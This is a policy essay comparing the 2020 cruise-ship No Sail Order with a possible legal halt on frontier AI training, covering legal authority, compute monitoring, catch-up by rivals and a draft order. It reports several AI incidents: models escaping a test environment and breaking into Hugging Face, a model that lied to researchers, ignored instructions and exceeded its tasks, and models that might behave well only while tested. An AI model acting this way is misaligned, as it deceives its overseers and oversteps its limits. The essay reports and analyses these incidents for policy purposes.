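The main federal agreement with AI companies is voluntary and gives the government no power to stop them. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors might give the government better evidence for a halt, but officials would still need a law that allows them to order one.

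Informal pressure can still delay a product. Perez reports that in June 2026 OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest. A company that wants good relations with the government may accept a delay of a few weeks, but it would have much more reason to resist an open-ended stop to its research.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits have also asked a court to block further development of the most advanced AI models, which no agency has done. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

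The warnings are useful evidence because the companies cannot easily dismiss the danger as fantasy. But under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that has not happened. Florida could show harm more easily because it could point to unemployment payments and idle ports. An injunction would also generally bind only the companies in the case, leaving their competitors free to continue training.

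### Should Congress authorize a halt in advance?

The strongest reasons to act early are speed and legal certainty. Officials with an express power would not have to search for a legal theory during an emergency, and companies would know the rules beforehand. Rozenshtein argues that if the government is going to switch models on and off, Congress should give it meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the Commerce order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a similar proposal to let the government block models that outside testers found unacceptably risky, with safeguards against political favoritism. But his proposal was about releasing models, and a company could agree to it without committing to stop training them.

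The trigger for a halt would be hard to define, because Congress would have to describe a danger that may not resemble anything seen so far. The CDC, by contrast, had already counted infections on several ships by March 2020. Of the two American bills, one is too broad because its precursor clause covers abilities that current models already have. The other, the Kill Switch Act, is too narrow because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Tom's Hardware pointed out that this exclusion would apply to an incident the sponsors cited, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

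Political abuse is a more serious risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce had not published its reasons or explained why it singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have acted out of sincere concern that the security flaw was serious, not out of hostility, but a company under a secret order has little means of showing otherwise. Rozenshtein, writing about the Defense Production Act, observed that a threat can change a company's behavior without reaching a court. A broad power to halt training would make such threats more credible.

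A halt would also delay the benefits of better models. CEPA, a foreign policy research institute, argued that the June order hurt the people defending computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Those harms came from taking existing models away. A halt on training would leave those models in use, so it would disrupt less at first, but the harm from delayed medicines, software and scientific results would grow each month.

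Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring a published finding, applying the halt to every developer above the same computing threshold, and ending it after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it. Some of the Transportation Security Administration's emergency rules already have a similar time limit. Choosing the trigger would still be difficult. Officials can apply a computing threshold consistently, but it measures the size of a training run, which only roughly indicates danger. Expert judgments about a model's abilities address the danger more directly, but they give officials more room to favor one company over another.

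## How a halt to AI training would resemble the cruise shutdown and how it would differ

If Congress gave officials the power to halt frontier AI training, they would still have to decide what to stop, for how long, and how to check compliance. The cruise shutdown is probably the nearest precedent from the pandemic, though it may still be a poor guide. The No Sail Order stopped one activity at a few large companies, whereas lockdowns and the eviction moratorium applied to millions of people and businesses.

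The comparison below appears to be new, as writers on AI have mostly used examples other than cruise ships. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, draws on nuclear and chemical weapons controls, financial regulation and emergency mobilization. In 2026 Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, looked for lessons in Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis and the "disjointed" response to COVID-19.

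The analogy between the cruise shutdown and a halt to AI training assumes that there are few operators, that outsiders can see whether they have stopped, and that they have their own reasons to stop. It also assumes that the harm has already occurred, that an operator who leaves takes the danger with it, that officials can test whether it is safe to restart, and that whatever is stopped is safe while idle.

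### Few companies, but many chips elsewhere

In April 2020, seven operators accounted for 95% of the ships under the CDC's order. Frontier AI is about as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. An order to these eight companies would therefore reach all five developers and most of the world's capacity.

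Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Even if they all stopped training, another company could rent some of the rest and start a large training run. The CDC did not have to worry about companies outside the cruise industry starting to run cruises.

Research is even more dispersed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two well-known models required the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. A halt on large training runs would not stop that kind of work. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers would still need large runs to find out which ones work.

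### What outsiders can see

A cruise ship carrying 3,000 passengers cannot leave Miami in secret, and the largest data centers are also hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips is harder to identify because it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

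Developers could still use those smaller sites for large training runs. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would need about a month to complete 10^25 operations, the level at which the Sanders-Casar bill would pause development. A thousand would need about ten months, so a patient developer could pass the limit at a site missed by satellite monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that developers may learn to combine many small clusters for one large run.

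Even at a known site, outsiders cannot tell what the chips are doing. In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its computing for research and training and half for serving customers, and satellite images cannot show which of the two a site is doing. Inspectors inside the building could learn more by measuring power use and network traffic, or by rerunning part of a job to check the company's description of it.

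Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos." Concealment is a serious problem for a treaty with China or a halt lasting years. It matters less for a short emergency order against well-known American companies, because a company that broke the order would need many employees, and often a cloud provider, to keep the secret.

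### Would the companies stop on their own?

Most cruise companies stopped sailing before the CDC ordered them to, as outbreaks occurred on board and foreign ports closed. A company that kept sailing could have gained a few weeks of fares, whereas an AI developer that keeps training while others stop might gain a lasting lead.

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Critics questioned the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that days earlier the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion, and Fortune (2026) also noted the planned share sale. Whatever its motive, Anthropic risked little by making the offer, because nobody can yet verify that every other leading developer has stopped.

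OpenAI showed more concrete restraint in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to be a major improvement. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision and cited safety. In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. The decision was more like a cruise line canceling one ship's voyage after a bad inspection than an industry shutdown, since OpenAI had already trained the model and introduced a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

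The money at stake is also larger. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, two and a half times what the three biggest cruise groups together lost in 2020. But AI companies could keep selling access to their existing models during a training halt, and could use some of their research chips to serve more customers, whereas idle cruise ships earned nothing. The first months of a halt might hurt AI companies less than the shutdown hurt cruise lines, although investors have paid for future models.

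Like the No Sail Order, a US order that bound every American AI company would keep companies from losing customers to domestic rivals when they stopped, but they could still lose customers to Chinese ones.

### Harm that has happened and harm that people fear

By the time the CDC acted, officials had counted more than 700 infections on the Diamond Princess alone. AI has caused real incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

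These incidents are far smaller than the catastrophe that most supporters of a halt want to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at a research institute that favors a halt, cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In the survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey is evidence of widespread concern, but it records opinions about a future technology, whereas the CDC had a count of sick passengers. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting for comparable evidence would mean acting too late, because governments would then have to control the use of a dangerous model as well as the training of new ones.

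The known AI incidents also support a remedy other than a halt on training. Cruises spread the virus, so stopping them addressed the cause directly. But the Firefox attacks came from a finished model, and a halt on training would leave such models in use.

A disaster might change the politics of halting AI training. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an older forum post, predicted that AI research would nearly shut down if the public could blame an AI lab for deaths on the scale of COVID-19. Chatham House argues more cautiously that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create them from scratch. The cruise shutdown supports this view. The CDC could act within weeks because it already had quarantine regulations, a ship inspection program and help from the Coast Guard. Officials responding to an AI disaster would have to build most of their equivalents during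 the emergency.

### When training moves abroad

A cruise ship removed a risk to American hospitals by leaving US waters. Moving a training run abroad would not offer the same protection, because the company could still make the finished model available in the United States over the internet, and an AI system that escaped human control could do damage from anywhere.

The US government has more power over AI developers than it had over the big cruise lines, which were incorporated abroad. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Congress could forbid American developers and cloud companies from running large training jobs anywhere in the world. The CDC had no such authority over a foreign ship that did not plan to return to the United States.

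Rivals already abroad are the bigger problem. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

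Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason why a rival could take longer to catch up than the time it is behind. In Gan's economic model, a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as the gap closes, so a rival six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. The mechanism is plausible, but the 12-month figure is not independent evidence, because Gan took it from another group's scenario and fitted the model to it.

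Brookings published an earlier critique of a US moratorium, arguing that it would have no force abroad and that companies could easily get around it at home, and concluding that the United States should stay at the forefront. This objection is strong against a halt of several years but weaker against one of three months, which would probably shrink the American lead without ending it.

A longer halt would need China's agreement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In Gan's summary of the plan, they reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart five years later. Each country declares its chips, and large training runs take place only in data centers that inspectors have audited. The Council on Foreign Relations considers such arms control extremely complex and argues that the race cannot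 slow down. The CDC needed no treaty because Canada, Australia and other countries closed their ports to protect their own people, whereas a government that wants to lead in AI has a reason to keep training when others stop.

### Knowing when to restart

The CDC could eventually judge whether a ship was ready to sail by using laboratory tests, counting 28 days without a case, and sending volunteers on a trial cruise. AI companies also have tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra did badly enough on some of them for OpenAI to shelve it. But the CDC was testing ships that already existed, while nobody can test a new model until someone has trained it, which a halt would forbid. Officials could try to predict how a new model would behave by testing smaller or older ones, but they might be wrong.

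Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed halt. These include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These goals are sensible, but honest officials could disagree for years about whether researchers had met them. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

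Cruise lines also benefited from vaccines developed by companies outside their industry. In AI, some of the researchers best placed to find a remedy work for the companies that would have to stop training, so a halt should let their safety research continue.

### Are the stopped assets safe while idle?

This premise failed even for cruises, because the virus kept spreading among crews on ships without passengers. A data center is safer in this respect because someone can turn off its chips, which need no live-in crew. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power as a reliable last resort.

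However, few proposals would switch off all existing AI models, because businesses and public services rely on them. The models still running would remain as dangerous as before. Gan's model separates the danger of using a capable AI model from the danger of training a stronger one. A pause removes only the danger from training, while the danger from use falls gradually if safety research continues.

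A halt also becomes harder to maintain over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a limit of 10^25 operations would, after two years, allow models that would have needed nine times as much computing when the limit was set. Companies and governments would also keep accumulating chips. In Gan's example, the trailing country could match the leader's paused capabilities in 12 months at the start of a pause, but in less than six months two years later. In the same example, a voluntary agreement between the two countries would stop being workable after about 19 months, because deterring cheating would cost at least one of them more than it gained. The exact date depends on assumptions about costs and payoffs that nobody can yet measure. Delay helped the CDC, by contrast, because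 better testing and then vaccines made cruises safer.

### The March order, redrafted for AI training

Assuming that Congress had supplied the authority, an AI version of the March 2020 order could be as short as the original:

1. Coverage. No American company, and nobody in the United States, may train a model with more than 10^25 operations. All the training that went into a model counts toward the total.
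2. Voluntary suspension. The order still covers companies that have already stopped.
3. Permitted activity. Companies may run finished models, train smaller ones and do safety research. They may save and secure an unfinished model, and may use up to 10^23 operations to correct a finished one.
4. Inspectors. Developers and data center owners must separately report large computing jobs and admit resident inspectors.
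5. Expiry. The order ends after 90 days. Officials may renew it once, for another 90 days, if they publish new findings. Only Congress may extend it further.
6. Restart. Officials may approve a particular training run earlier if the company passes published tests and agrees to train the model in stages.

A limit on training compute would take the place of the CDC's limit of 250 people, and is similarly arbitrary. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and only four included a limit above which training would be illegal. One set the limit at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, a thousandfold range. A limit of 10^25 would stop new frontier models without affecting most smaller developers, but it would have allowed DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model that took about 4×10^24 operations to train.

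A computing limit is also harder to apply than a passenger limit. The Coast Guard certifies a ship's capacity before it sails, but a developer could stop training just below the threshold and later continue under another name, so the redraft counts all earlier training. Inspectors would have to work quickly. If OpenAI could have run all the chips it had at the end of 2025 on one job, at 40% of their rated speed, it could have passed 10^25 operations in about four hours.

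The No Sail Order's exclusion for companies that had voluntarily suspended operations would not suit a halt to AI training. The CDC dropped the exclusion after a month, and officials would find it harder to check that an AI company had stopped training than that a cruise line had stopped sailing. Removing the exclusion takes away a reward for stopping early, but officials could partly restore it by letting companies that do so propose their own inspection arrangements.

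The March order let crews do whatever kept a ship seaworthy, much as a halt to AI training might let developers save an unfinished model. Allowing finished models to keep running is riskier, because they can help design their successors. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Even so, similar agents could spend a halt looking for cheaper ways to train models.

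The redraft allows that risk because it would last at most 180 days. At the past rate of progress, a training run at the 10^25 limit could by then achieve what once took about 1.7×10^25 operations, although AI agents could speed up that progress. A halt lasting years would probably have to restrict research too. Scher lists 28 possible measures, most of them ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and automated reviews of company code. Some are not ready to use, and many would intrude on researchers far more than the CDC's order did on cruise executives.

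The March order gave officials access to ships and their logs, and similar inspections would suit a halt to AI training. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judged that there were no technological hurdles to inspecting and continuously monitoring data centers, but that tracking chips through their own hardware was far from ready. Officials could also rely less on companies' own reports than the CDC did. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so inspectors could compare their records with those of the cloud providers. This would not work as well for Google and Meta, which own large data centers.

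The March order effectively lasted 30 days, which is too short for AI because a company could reschedule its next training run. The 180-day maximum roughly matches the estimate of how long China would need to catch up, but it is longer than the smallest recent US lead, which was four months. Officials should therefore have to show that the United States still has enough of a lead, or that China has also stopped, before they renew the order.

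The March order had no equivalent of the restart clause. The CDC described the halt as a "necessary pause in operations" to give officials and the industry time to prepare a plan, but it did not say what would make a plan good enough. The redraft borrows from the later permit system. The closest equivalent to that system's simulated voyages is training a model in stages and having outside testers examine it at each one. This testing could catch a model that openly disobeys, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, but might miss one that behaves well only during tests.

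The expiry date would keep officials from leaving companies idle for months while they wrote the tests, as the CDC left cruise lines idle while it wrote its instructions. It would also let training resume after 180 days even if nobody had found a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.
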